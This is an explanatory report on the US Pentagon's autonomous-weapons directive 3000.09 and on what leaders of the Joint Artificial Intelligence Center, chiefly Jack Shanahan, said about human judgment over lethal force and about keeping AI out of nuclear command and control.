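# What leaders of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center said about autonomous weapons and nuclear command and control

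## The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) was the first central office for artificial intelligence in the US Defense Department, or Pentagon. The department set it up in June 2018 to move AI out of the laboratory and into use across the armed services. The JAIC first worked on software to predict when helicopter parts would fail and software to map wildfires from aerial imagery, and later took on projects closer to combat.

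Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan of the Air Force was the JAIC's first director, from December 2018 until he retired in June 2020. He had previously led Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone video, a job that had overwhelmed human analysts. Nand Mulchandani, a Silicon Valley executive who had joined the JAIC as chief technology officer, was acting director until Lt. Gen. Michael Groen of the Marine Corps became its last director in October 2020. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon formed the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) in late 2021 from the JAIC and several other offices. The merger was complete in 2022, when the JAIC stopped operating as an independent entity, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability*.

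The JAIC fielded AI but did not write weapons policy. The office of the under secretary of defense for policy does that, and it produced Directive 3000.09, the department's rule on autonomy in weapon systems. Under the current version, the JAIC's successor advises the secretary of defense, issues guidance on testing AI and has a seat on a working group, but it has no vote on whether a weapon goes ahead. So when the center's directors spoke about autonomous weapons, they were describing a rule that other officials had written and applied.

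### How Directive 3000.09 works

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) in November of that year. With one set of changes in May 2017, it stayed in force throughout the JAIC's existence. A revised version replaced it in January 2023 but left the main definitions and the central standard almost unchanged.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The 2012 version, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, said "a human operator", but the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. The definition includes weapons that a person can watch and override, which the directive calls "operator-supervised".

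A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot, and guide itself to the target. "Fire and forget" homing missiles also count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on.

The glossary defines a group narrowly, so a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one but a model of tank does not. If an operator sends a weapon to hit any tank of a given model, the weapon selects which tank to hit and is therefore autonomous.

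The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or any system that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion appears to cover software like Maven's, which analyzes video but does not fire weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, disputes this boundary and argues that the software-driven kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, should be treated as a weapon system in its own right.

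Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must both be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines 17 terms but not this phrase, so its meaning has to be inferred from the surrounding requirements. Testing must give sufficient confidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. None of these requirements obliges a person to approve each strike, so the judgment can come earlier, when someone decides to launch a particular weapon in a particular place for a particular length of time.

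Most new autonomous weapons also need a senior review. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that test plans exist, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. At that stage, the reviewers need test results, working training and doctrine, a completed legal review, and a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

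Four categories are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks by engaging "materiel", meaning equipment and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel in defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel.

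It follows that a weapon which selects people as targets by itself always needs senior review. The directive does not forbid it.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. The one-sentence provision does not define urgency or include an expiry date. The waiver covers only this review. The human-judgment standard, the testing rules and the duty to conduct a legal review are in other parts of the directive and still apply.

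The directive bans no type of weapon. When the 2023 revision came out, Breaking Defense quoted Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw it, as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The directive also does not require a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published before the revision, noted that the phrase had never appeared in department policy, and it does not appear in the 2023 text either. But in 2026 a department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". That is hard to reconcile with a document that defines weapons needing no further human intervention and sets out how to get them approved.

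### In the loop, on the loop and meaningful human control

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate the terms for different kinds of autonomous weapon. People also confuse the phrases for human involvement. An example helps to separate them. A commander launches a munition that flies to a set area, searches it for radar emitters of a certain type and dives on the first match. The munition has no link back to the people who launched it.

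| Standard | What it asks for | Does the munition meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person must approve an action before the machine takes it | No. Nobody approves the strike on the emitter that the munition finds |
| Human on the loop | The machine can act by itself while a person watches and can step in | No. A data link and an abort command would change the answer |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise judgment over the use of force, though not necessarily over each strike | It can, if the limits, testing and training satisfy the reviewers |
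| Meaningful human control | No agreed definition. Strict versions want a person who knows enough about the particular target and its surroundings to judge the attack, and who can stop it in time | Not on a strict version |

Under the directive, this munition is an autonomous weapon because the commander chose a type of target and a place rather than a specific target group. If intelligence had instead located one air-defense battery, the crew could have fired a homing missile so that only that battery was in the seeker's view. A missile built only for that use would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review.

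The searching munition is not exempt from senior review. Adding a data link would make it an operator-supervised weapon, but the exemptions for supervised weapons cover defense, and this munition goes out to find targets. However, the exemption for protecting uncrewed vehicles is not limited to intercepting incoming attacks, so a program office could perhaps argue that it covers a supervised version sent ahead to clear radars from the path of a group of drones.

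If launching a weapon counts as approving the attack, then any weapon that a person launches has a human in the loop, and the phrase no longer distinguishes one weapon from another. The official who spoke to NOTUS may have been using the phrase this way, and on that reading the commander in the first row of the table did approve the attack.

The last row, meaningful human control, is the most contested. Many arms control advocates want it as the standard in a treaty. If the first matching radar stands next to a school, the commander will have judged the search area acceptable an hour earlier, but nobody will have judged the strike itself. A strict version of the standard would rule out the munition for that reason. A looser version that required only tight limits on area, time and target type might allow the same munition over open sea.

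### The AI ethical principles of 2020

The JAIC came closest to policymaking with broader principles that covered all military AI. Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted five principles in a memorandum of February 21, 2020, after a proposal from the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel. Military AI was to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The department made the JAIC the focal point for putting the principles into practice.

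Two of the five principles bear directly on weapons. Under one of them, "responsible", department personnel are to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they develop, deploy and use AI. The wording is close to the directive's. Both use the flexible word "appropriate", and neither specifies when personnel must exercise judgment.

The "governable" principle requires engineers to build in "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is weaker than requiring a human on the loop, because the principle does not specify who or what does the disengaging. The board's draft had expressly allowed for human or automated disengagement. The radar-seeking munition could therefore comply without a data link if, for example, it reliably shut itself down on leaving its search area.

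### The 2023 revision and the order for another

When the JAIC's leaders were in office, the directive and the principles were separate documents, and it was unclear how they fitted together. The 2023 revision settled that by writing the principles into the directive. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 original, went through the new text paragraph by paragraph in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He paid particular attention to the unchanged phrase about human judgment, because American diplomats had built their position at the United Nations around it.

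Some of the changes tightened the rule. The old text limited the duration of an engagement, and the new text also limits its geographic area. Scharre concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon without both limits. An approved weapon needs a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms, mission or intended targets. Program offices must also document any finding that a weapon is exempt, whereas the acquisition process previously did not require anyone to check whether the rule applied.

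Other changes loosened the rule. Testing once had to "ensure" that a weapon would work as intended and now has to "provide sufficient confidence" that it will. The rule also no longer requires an exempt, supervised defensive weapon to be in the same place as the people it protects, who could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Scharre points out that the Pentagon can now put a system like Aegis, the Navy's ship-based air and missile defense, on an uncrewed vessel without special approval.

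Much of the rest of the update was procedural. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for program managers and a working group to advise them, but no major new limits. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists the department's own schedule for reissuing directives as one reason for the update. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the updated directive inadequate.

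Reviewers must now also check that an AI-enabled weapon is consistent with the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for carrying out the principles. Government auditors found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts unfinished as of April 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The office responsible had filled three of its ten positions as of February 2026.

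In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. On June 5, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until September 3, to issue a new version and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum generally aims to speed up the adoption of AI. Its policy section requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and holds commanders accountable for how their units use it, but does not mention human judgment over the use of force. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary that a rushed update could shorten testing or limit that judgment. PureSource News reported that Shanahan responded that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen".

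The update was still pending in late July, and news searches to early December 2026 found no report of its release. The January 2023 text is therefore the latest known public version. Outsiders cannot easily judge how strictly officials apply it because, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes, the department has disclosed little about how it has used the review or which weapons have gone through it.

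## What the center's leaders said about AI and lethal force

The JAIC's directors spoke about autonomous weapons mainly at hearings, press briefings and conferences. Full transcripts exist for only some of these events. For the rest there are only news reports, where readers can easily mistake a reporter's summary for the speaker's own words. The difference matters most for the claim that a person will always make the final decision to kill.

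### The Senate testimony of March 2019

Shanahan had run the JAIC for just over two months when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on March 12, 2019. Senator Gary Peters of Michigan asked the witnesses to name their biggest ethical concerns about military AI. The transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives Within the Department of Defense* (2021) gives Shanahan's whole answer, so it is better evidence than any of the news reports.

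Shanahan began by saying that the algorithms Project Maven had fielded were "light years away from SKYNET and full autonomous weapon systems". (Skynet is the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.) He acknowledged that lethal autonomous weapons alarmed people outside the Defense Department more than any other subject, but said that "autonomy in weapon systems is governed by DOD policy today", meaning Directive 3000.09. He also said that Maven had rigorously tested every algorithm before fielding it. If the department began to discuss fully autonomous systems, he said, "that level of rigor and discipline will only continue to increase".

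He worried most about how the algorithms performed, since some failed in ways their builders had not foreseen. Peter Highnam, deputy director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, had shown the senators two examples earlier in the hearing. In one, a layer of digital noise left a photograph of a panda looking unchanged to people but led a trained classifier to label it a gibbon with high certainty. In the other, a small sticker on a stop sign led a system to read it as a speed limit sign. Highnam said an enemy could use such tricks as a new kind of camouflage. In a weapon that chooses its own targets, the same kind of error could cause a strike on the wrong object, which makes the testing Shanahan promised especially important.

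The limits he listed were the law of war, international humanitarian law, the rules of engagement and "commanders' judgment". He did not promise that a person would approve each strike, and the directive allows commanders to exercise their judgment before launch. The phrase "light years away" described the software of 2019, so it was a reason not to worry yet, but one that would stop applying as the software improved.

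Senator Mazie Hirono asked in a written follow-up who in the department was responsible for the ethical use of AI. Shanahan answered that the responsibility "will be widely shared across the Department", from system developers to end users. His answer does not identify whom a senator should contact after a bad strike, though it may accurately describe a large bureaucracy.

### Shanahan at Georgetown University

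Shanahan was talking about combat more directly by late August 2019. At a Pentagon briefing that month, Breaking Defense reported, he announced that the JAIC's biggest project for the next fiscal year would be "AI for maneuver and fires". The applications he listed included target development, faster links from sensors to weapons, and "autonomous and swarming systems". He also complained that people tend to jump to a "killer robot" discussion, and said the work at Maven and the JAIC was as far from that as anyone could imagine.

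Shanahan argued for AI in combat on moral grounds, saying that people make terrible mistakes there. He told reporters that during the 1991 Gulf War, an aircraft from one of his former squadrons fired a missile at an American Patriot battery that the crew had mistaken for an Iraqi air-defense unit, killing American soldiers. He said he was "convinced" that AI would have prevented it.

The story is a good argument for software that checks a crew's target against other data before the crew fires, but a weaker one for letting software choose the target. Software with the wrong data about who owned which radars could have made the same mistake, perhaps more than once before anyone noticed.

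In September 2019 Shanahan spoke at the Kalaris Intelligence Conference at Georgetown University. The talk is best known for the exception he made for nuclear command and control, but he also discussed conventional weapons. According to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control*, he declined to go "straight to 'lethal autonomous weapons systems'" but said that "we will use artificial intelligence in our weapons systems" to gain a competitive advantage, save lives and help deter war.

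He said the JAIC would begin with "limited narrow use cases", such as a small quadcopter drone that helps troops clear a cave, and prove that each one worked before anyone produced it at scale. Experiments, simulations and wargames would show what a system could and could not do. He thought AI could reduce civilian casualties but never eliminate them.

### Did he promise that a human would always decide?

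The strongest promise linked to the JAIC under Shanahan appears in the same Breaking Defense report, which says that even once the Pentagon puts AI into weapons, "the final decision to use lethal force will always remain in human hands". This goes further than Directive 3000.09, whose standard is appropriate human judgment.

The sentence is the reporter's and contains no quotation marks. The report does quote Shanahan on "the ultimate human decision", but he was talking about nuclear weapons. His quoted remarks on conventional weapons are about competitive advantage, careful testing and fewer civilian deaths, and they fit the directive without going beyond it.

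However, Defense One's *The Pentagon is ‘Absolutely Unapologetic’ About Pursuing AI-Powered Weapons* also paraphrased Shanahan as saying that humans would always stay in the loop. He was speaking in March 2019, six months before the Georgetown event, at an event held by a Washington chapter of AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association. Two outlets reported much the same thing on two occasions, and news reports leave out most of what a speaker says, so he may well have used a phrase like this.

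If he did, he may have meant it loosely, in the sense that the commander who launches the radar-seeking munition has approved the attack. The "human hands" sentence would then be compatible with the directive. One reason to prefer this reading is that the Breaking Defense report describes the less demanding "human on the loop" as the Pentagon's standard term by then.

Reporters also tended to make the written policy sound stricter than it was. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* described the 2012 directive as requiring humans to be in control of automated weapons. Nextgov's *How the Pentagon’s JAIC Says It’s Prioritizing Ethics In Its AI-Driven Pursuits* (2020) described it as requiring "an appropriate level of human control". The directive uses the word "judgment", and much of the argument among diplomats and campaigners has been about the difference between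 judgment and control. A reporter who believed the policy already guaranteed human control could easily have taken Shanahan's defense of it as the same guarantee.

Shanahan's description of future war also counts against the strict reading. At the August briefing he said that against an equal opponent he would not have hours or days to make decisions: "It may be seconds and microseconds." VentureBeat's *The U.S. military, algorithmic warfare, and big tech* reported similar remarks about "algorithmic warfare", in which events move faster than people can make decisions and forces have to rely on AI to some degree. Nobody can approve individual strikes in microseconds. In that kind of war, promising a human decision on every strike would have meant accepting defeat in some exchanges, and Shanahan said repeatedly that the United States must not lose.

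So his quoted words support the directive's weaker standard, and the stronger promise appears only in paraphrase. A promise from the JAIC would not have bound the Pentagon anyway.

### The turn to warfighting

In an interview from around the end of 2019, the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Shanahan said that if the military could not perform a mission with AI ethically and responsibly, "then we will not use AI for that mission". He added that the department does not field technology for critical missions without substantial evidence that it works. This broad commitment does not specify who decides whether a use is ethical, or by what standard.

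The interviewer, from the research center at West Point, asked what would happen if rivals took steps that the United States would not. Shanahan accepted that authoritarian governments face fewer barriers to fielding AI, but argued that their advantage would be temporary and that safe and ethical methods would prevail in the long run. That assurance will not help American commanders much during a war. If a rival's weapons perform better because they fire without waiting for permission, those commanders will want the same. In the same interview, Shanahan said he expected "widespread use of autonomous systems" in future wars.

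On his last day in charge of the JAIC, in May 2020, Shanahan told an online audience that the center was ready to bring AI to the battlefield. FedScoop's *Military’s AI hub is ready to think about war* listed the parts of the new Joint Warfighting initiative, including linking the command networks of all the services, coordinating weapons from different units to make them more lethal, and disrupting enemy communications. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had just won a contract worth up to $800 million to support the work. FedScoop summarized that the JAIC would not turn *immediately* to "killer robots". This is again the reporter's wording, and again a statement about timing.

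Shanahan said, "I would say we have to go faster." He also warned that bad data, including data planted by an enemy, could still fool most AI systems, and said that the JAIC should set the "gold standard" for testing. These two aims are in tension. He liked to send early versions of software to troops and improve them with feedback, as Maven had done, and he estimated that Maven's first version delivered 50 to 60 percent of the eventual goal. That approach is sensible for a tool that sorts video for an analyst who can ignore it, but software that directs fire could kill many people if it were fielded that unfinished. Shanahan's insistence on testing suggests that he understood this risk.

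Shanahan said that NATO members preferred lower-risk uses of AI, such as disaster relief, and that some suspected the American effort focused too much on lethal weapons. In January 2020, after meetings in Brussels, he criticized the wider European debate, saying some countries risked "becoming immobilized by debates about regulation and the ethics" of military AI.

### Mulchandani and Groen

At Mulchandani's first Pentagon press conference, on July 8, 2020, a reporter asked him about the "lethal" AI that Shanahan had reportedly said was about to enter field tests. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI Gains ‘Overwhelming Support’ From Tech Firms* (2020), Mulchandani answered that many of the JAIC's products would go into weapons systems, but "none of them right now are going to be autonomous weapons systems". VentureBeat's *The Pentagon’s AI director talks killer robots, facial recognition,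 and China* quotes him as adding that "we're still governed by 3000.09". He called the killer robot an "outer edge case" and said that neither the hardware nor the software was anywhere near it.

He then said of the JAIC's flagship warfighting product that "it will involve operators, human in the loop, human control". No other leader of the center came closer to the strict promise in quoted words, but he was describing only one product. As an example of the warfighting work, he described an assistant for coordinating artillery and air support. Staff who do that job may have 10 to 15 chat windows moving at once, and the assistant reads the messages and picks out the important ones. A person still decides whether to fire, but could decide wrongly if the software buried a message that friendly troops had moved into the target area.

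Two months later Mulchandani went further, telling Nextgov, "There's no lethal autonomous weapon systems being deployed or fielded." He also confirmed that "we are doing research and work in autonomy". His denial is easy to believe if he meant only the JAIC's own products. If he meant the whole Pentagon, it is harder to reconcile with the directive, which counts supervised defenses as autonomous, including the Navy's Aegis, in service for decades. He was probably using "lethal autonomous weapon" in the popular sense of a machine that hunts people, which excludes defensive systems.

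Like Shanahan, he based his argument on what the technology could do at the time and on an existing rule, though that rule does not ban any type of weapon.

Groen said less about the subject than either of them. His clearest remarks came at a press conference on April 9, 2021, with Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary representing the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. According to Rev's *Pentagon Briefing Transcript on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Groen credited the United States with "a rock solid ethical baseline" that shapes its testing, its policy and its trust in AI. He said China was exporting autonomous systems, with "no ethical baseline, no sets of controls, no transparency", to countries with ugly conflicts under way.

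Groen's contrast is about process. He did not say that American weapons would leave the decision to a person, or that the Chinese exports did not. A country could have an excellent ethical baseline, in his sense of testing and policy, and still field weapons that select their own targets. A reporter asked Work about the human element in AI and public worries about turning it into weapons, but Work talked about China's global ambitions instead. Groen came closest to discussing human control of weapons when he said AI could help keep fires "safe" and "focused on good targets" by improving the information behind a decision. More direct remarks by him on the subject are hard to find.

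Craig Martell, who then headed the JAIC's successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, was blunter. In February 2024 he told a government symposium that the military could no longer count on having a person approve each decision a machine makes, according to The Washington Times (2024). He still held that someone would always be accountable for what the technology did. His position is consistent with the directive but contradicts what Defense One reported Shanahan as saying five years earlier.

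### Shanahan after retirement

Shanahan's assurances in office depended on testing, a weak point he has discussed more candidly since leaving the Air Force. He later said at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or any other software that needs continuous updates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He still thought nobody in the world was better at testing than the American services when development was linear. The Air Force used to upgrade its big software systems in blocks every couple of years, which left time for several stages of trials. Testers don't have that time when engineers retrain a model every few weeks.

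This matters for autonomous weapons because the directive relies on reviews at fixed points. A substantial change to the algorithms triggers a new review, but somebody has to judge which changes are substantial, and many small updates can add up to a large one. Shanahan published a framework for military AI risk in 2024 and a paper in 2025 on overseeing autonomous systems throughout their whole life. Such oversight better suits software that keeps changing after it reaches the troops.

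In February 2026 Shanahan sided with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, in a dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Shanahan's own program had lost Google as a contractor in 2018 after Google employees protested, but he called Anthropic's limits reasonable and wrote on social media that large language models were not ready for use in fully autonomous weapons.

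Shanahan objected to today's language models but did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons. His position is close to what he told the Senate in 2019, that he thought in terms of "artificial narrow intelligence", meaning software built for one bounded task. Testers can try a narrow target-recognition system against the targets, weather and decoys it is likely to encounter. A language model accepts almost any input and can fail in ways that testers did not anticipate, so it is poorly suited to the testing his argument depends on. His objection would not apply to a narrower system that passed those tests or, in principle, to a much more reliable language model.

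## What Shanahan said about AI and nuclear weapons

Shanahan expected rigorous testing to make AI safe enough for conventional weapons, but made an exception for nuclear command and control. Testing is also hardest there, because no country has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945 and engineers have almost no real cases to test a system against.

### NC2 and NC3

US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), though people often confuse them. NC2 is the exercise of the president's authority over nuclear weapons, including planning, monitoring threats, deciding whether to use a weapon and carrying out the decision. NC3 is the equipment, procedures and people through which the president exercises that authority, such as warning satellites, radars and the radio transmitters that reach submarines. Shanahan writes in *Artificial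 Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems.

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, divides nuclear command and control into three stages: detect, decide and direct. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then its commander, described them in testimony to the Senate in March 2025. Satellites and radars detect an attack, the president and advisers decide what to do, and communications links carry the order to the forces. A machine that ordered a launch on its own would take over the last two stages. Software that helped analysts tell a missile from a false signal would work only in the first stage, though the president would still rely on it.

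### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019, a few weeks before Shanahan's talk at Georgetown, the national security website War on the Rocks published a proposal to automate all three stages. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that American leaders were running out of time to respond to an attack. Both men taught nuclear deterrence, and McGiffin was a retired Air Force colonel.

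Soviet bombers of the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A RAND engineer quoted in the article estimates that a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and take roundabout routes to avoid radar, and an enemy could use them to knock out parts of the command network before the main attack.

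Lowther and McGiffin suggested that the president could choose in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, pick the matching response from the approved list, and send the order.

A dead hand is a system that would order nuclear retaliation automatically if the country's leaders were killed. The Soviet version, Perimeter, was meant for the exceptional case in which Soviet leaders feared losing control of their forces, and they had to activate it first. The American system would have gone further by choosing the response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat". Because it would have acted on a warning, a false one could have started a nuclear war.

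The text is more cautious than the title. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the United States "may need to develop" such a system, and they listed three other options:

- forces that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate afterwards, such as missiles on trucks and trains;
- better intelligence on enemy preparations, combined with a policy of striking first;
- American missiles close to enemy territory, to put rivals under the same time pressure and push them toward arms control.

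They conceded that AI "is no panacea". The program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing it over and over, but nobody can practice nuclear war that way. They thought AI might relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree", and said their main concern was not which option the country chose.

Their case for automation is strongest if the United States must respond before the enemy's weapons land. The first alternative on their own list shows that it doesn't have to. Missile submarines at sea are very hard to find, so a president with only six minutes' warning could wait and still retaliate. An attack that killed everyone with authority to order retaliation is a harder problem, but a machine that launches on warning solves it only by risking a launch on a false alarm.

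Critics responded quickly. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the plan as giving AI control over the launch button. *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), published on War on the Rocks itself, argued that an American dead hand should remain "a dead issue".

### "One area where I pause"

Shanahan had read the proposal before he spoke at Georgetown. Breaking Defense reported that his "immediate answer" was "No. We do not." He had first told the audience that they would find "no stronger proponent" of AI across the Defense Department, but that nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause".

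Shanahan ruled out a machine that chooses a response and orders a launch, saying "No. We do not." His word "pause" is weaker and suggests hesitation about the rest of nuclear command and control. He called the use of nuclear weapons "the ultimate human decision", which would be a reason to keep machines out of it however good they became. He also mentioned "the immaturity of technology today" and wanted plenty of time for testing, but that reason gets weaker as the technology improves.

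None of Shanahan's quoted remarks addresses AI that helps detect a launch, analyze intelligence or lay out options for the president. Some of this work was already automated. Lowther and McGiffin trace automated threat detection and message handling back to the 1960s, and Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes current early-warning systems as semi-automated.

Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reported that two specialists debated this middle ground in January 2025. Neither wanted a machine to decide on a launch. Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, argued that if AI could classify a missile and work out its flight path sooner, the president would have more of the half hour left to think. Scharre, who had led the drafting of Directive 3000.09, asked what data anyone would train the system on. He feared that it would perform well in peacetime, win people's trust and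 then fail in a crisis unlike anything in its training data.

Scharre's objection applies more strongly to software that judges an enemy's intentions than to software that tracks missiles. Countries test missiles regularly, and a missile in a war follows the same physics as one in a test. But there are very few examples of a government preparing for nuclear war. Shanahan's 2019 answer is compatible with either side of the debate.

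Breaking Defense headlined its report on the Georgetown talk "No AI For Nuclear Command & Control", which is broader than anything it quotes Shanahan as saying. According to the same report, the JAIC had no part in the multibillion-dollar modernization of NC3. His remark therefore did not bind the people deciding what to put into the new systems.

### The harder risks in the 2025 article

Shanahan wrote about the subject again in September 2025 in *Arms Control Today*, the journal of the Arms Control Association. He still held that only people should decide to launch nuclear weapons, but he now called automated launch "well understood and relatively easy to proscribe". He was more worried about "false confidence in the information" that reaches leaders, an area his 2019 remarks had left open. He described four risks.

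An error in one AI system can cascade through others. Suppose image-recognition software mistakes a convoy of trucks for mobile missile launchers leaving their base. A second program adds the launchers to a map of enemy forces, and a third uses the map to raise its estimate that an attack is coming. An officer sees three screens that agree, but all of them depend on the same mistaken label. Shanahan expects automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, to be worse in a crisis, when people have little time and are under extreme stress. An enemy could also cause such errors on purpose by corrupting data or faking a video of a leader. Several models working together may also behave in ways that nobody programmed.

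Having a person check the output is only a partial safeguard. In an endnote, Shanahan says he is "equally wary" of people who dismiss a machine's output and rely on gut instinct.

Shanahan says AI in conventional systems could influence a nuclear decision indirectly, and he names his old program, Project Maven, as that kind of system. The image software in the example might belong to an ordinary intelligence unit with no nuclear role. The president might not know that AI had influenced the intelligence, and a safety review limited to NC3 would not cover the software.

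Shanahan thinks language models that shape intelligence assessments are a more immediate risk than people realize. An analyst might use a chatbot to summarize reports, and a sentence from the summary could pass through several documents into a briefing on nuclear options without anyone recording where it came from. He judged the models of 2025 too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. That judgment may not hold for later models, but he also points out that very little real-world data on nuclear decisions exists to train them on, a shortage that better models do not fix.

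**AI agents** are programs that pursue a goal through a series of actions, with little or no supervision. Shanahan says it is much harder to enforce limits on what an agent does than to direct it to a task. He leaves open whether agents could ever be used safely in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

He also describes a danger that could arise even if no country put AI into its command systems. If AI could reliably track submarines and mobile launchers, a country might stop believing that its forces would survive a first strike. In a crisis, it would then have a reason to fire first, even with a person in charge of the launch.

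### His remedies

Shanahan mostly asks governments to study AI in every system that affects nuclear decisions, including conventional ones, and to map its possible influences from the most likely to the most dangerous. He wants outside experts to help, and teams playing the enemy to attack the systems to find weaknesses. He says wargames are necessary but not enough, because no current simulation captures the whole NC3 enterprise in a real crisis. He says the studies have to start now because leaders may have no time during a crisis to ask how AI shaped the advice they receive.

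Shanahan's most specific proposal would require officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. This would take little effort and would help when an analyst used a chatbot to write a summary, provided that the analyst reported it. It would work less well after a sentence from the summary had passed through several offices, since the last author might not know where it came from. A record attached to the text from the start would be more reliable.

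Shanahan also calls for firm limits on what agents may do and for people to be ready to step in as soon as a system behaves unexpectedly. He wants leaders of nuclear states to commit publicly to human control and to discuss the subject in official and unofficial talks, though he thought formal agreements were unlikely in the near term.

Shanahan says there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from a dangerous step until they understand it, but he also says the goal is "not to halt AI adoption". He allows for outright bans where a study finds the combined risks too great, but he sets no threshold and does not say whether a system should stay out of use until its study is finished. A military could therefore accept nearly everything in the article and keep installing AI during the studies.

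Shanahan does see good uses for AI, including warhead design and weapon safety. But he concludes that machines cannot replicate certain human qualities, including deductive reasoning and moral judgment. Deductive reasoning is a weak basis for a permanent rule, because AI systems have become very good at it. His appeal to human responsibility is stronger, because it does not depend on people reasoning better than machines.

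### Was anyone planning to put AI into NC3?

Shanahan wrote in the article that there was "no evidence" that any nuclear state, including the United States, intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for nuclear decisions. Breaking Defense had likewise described nuclear command and control in January 2025 as still off-limits while the military experimented with AI elsewhere. But Shanahan thought indirect integration, through neighboring systems, was almost certain.

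But Shanahan also quotes testimony that Cotton, the officer in charge of the nuclear forces, gave six months before Shanahan's article appeared. The full text is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's claim because it is evidence of intent to adopt AI in nuclear systems. In a section on NC3, Cotton described "tailored incorporation" of AI and machine learning as key to the system's long-term viability. He also saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture".

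Shanahan's quotation replaces this last sentence with an ellipsis and omits the word "human" from Cotton's statement that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". The missing word makes Strategic Command sound keener on automation than it was, while the missing sentence is the best evidence against Shanahan's own claim, so the errors do not look like an attempt to favor one side.

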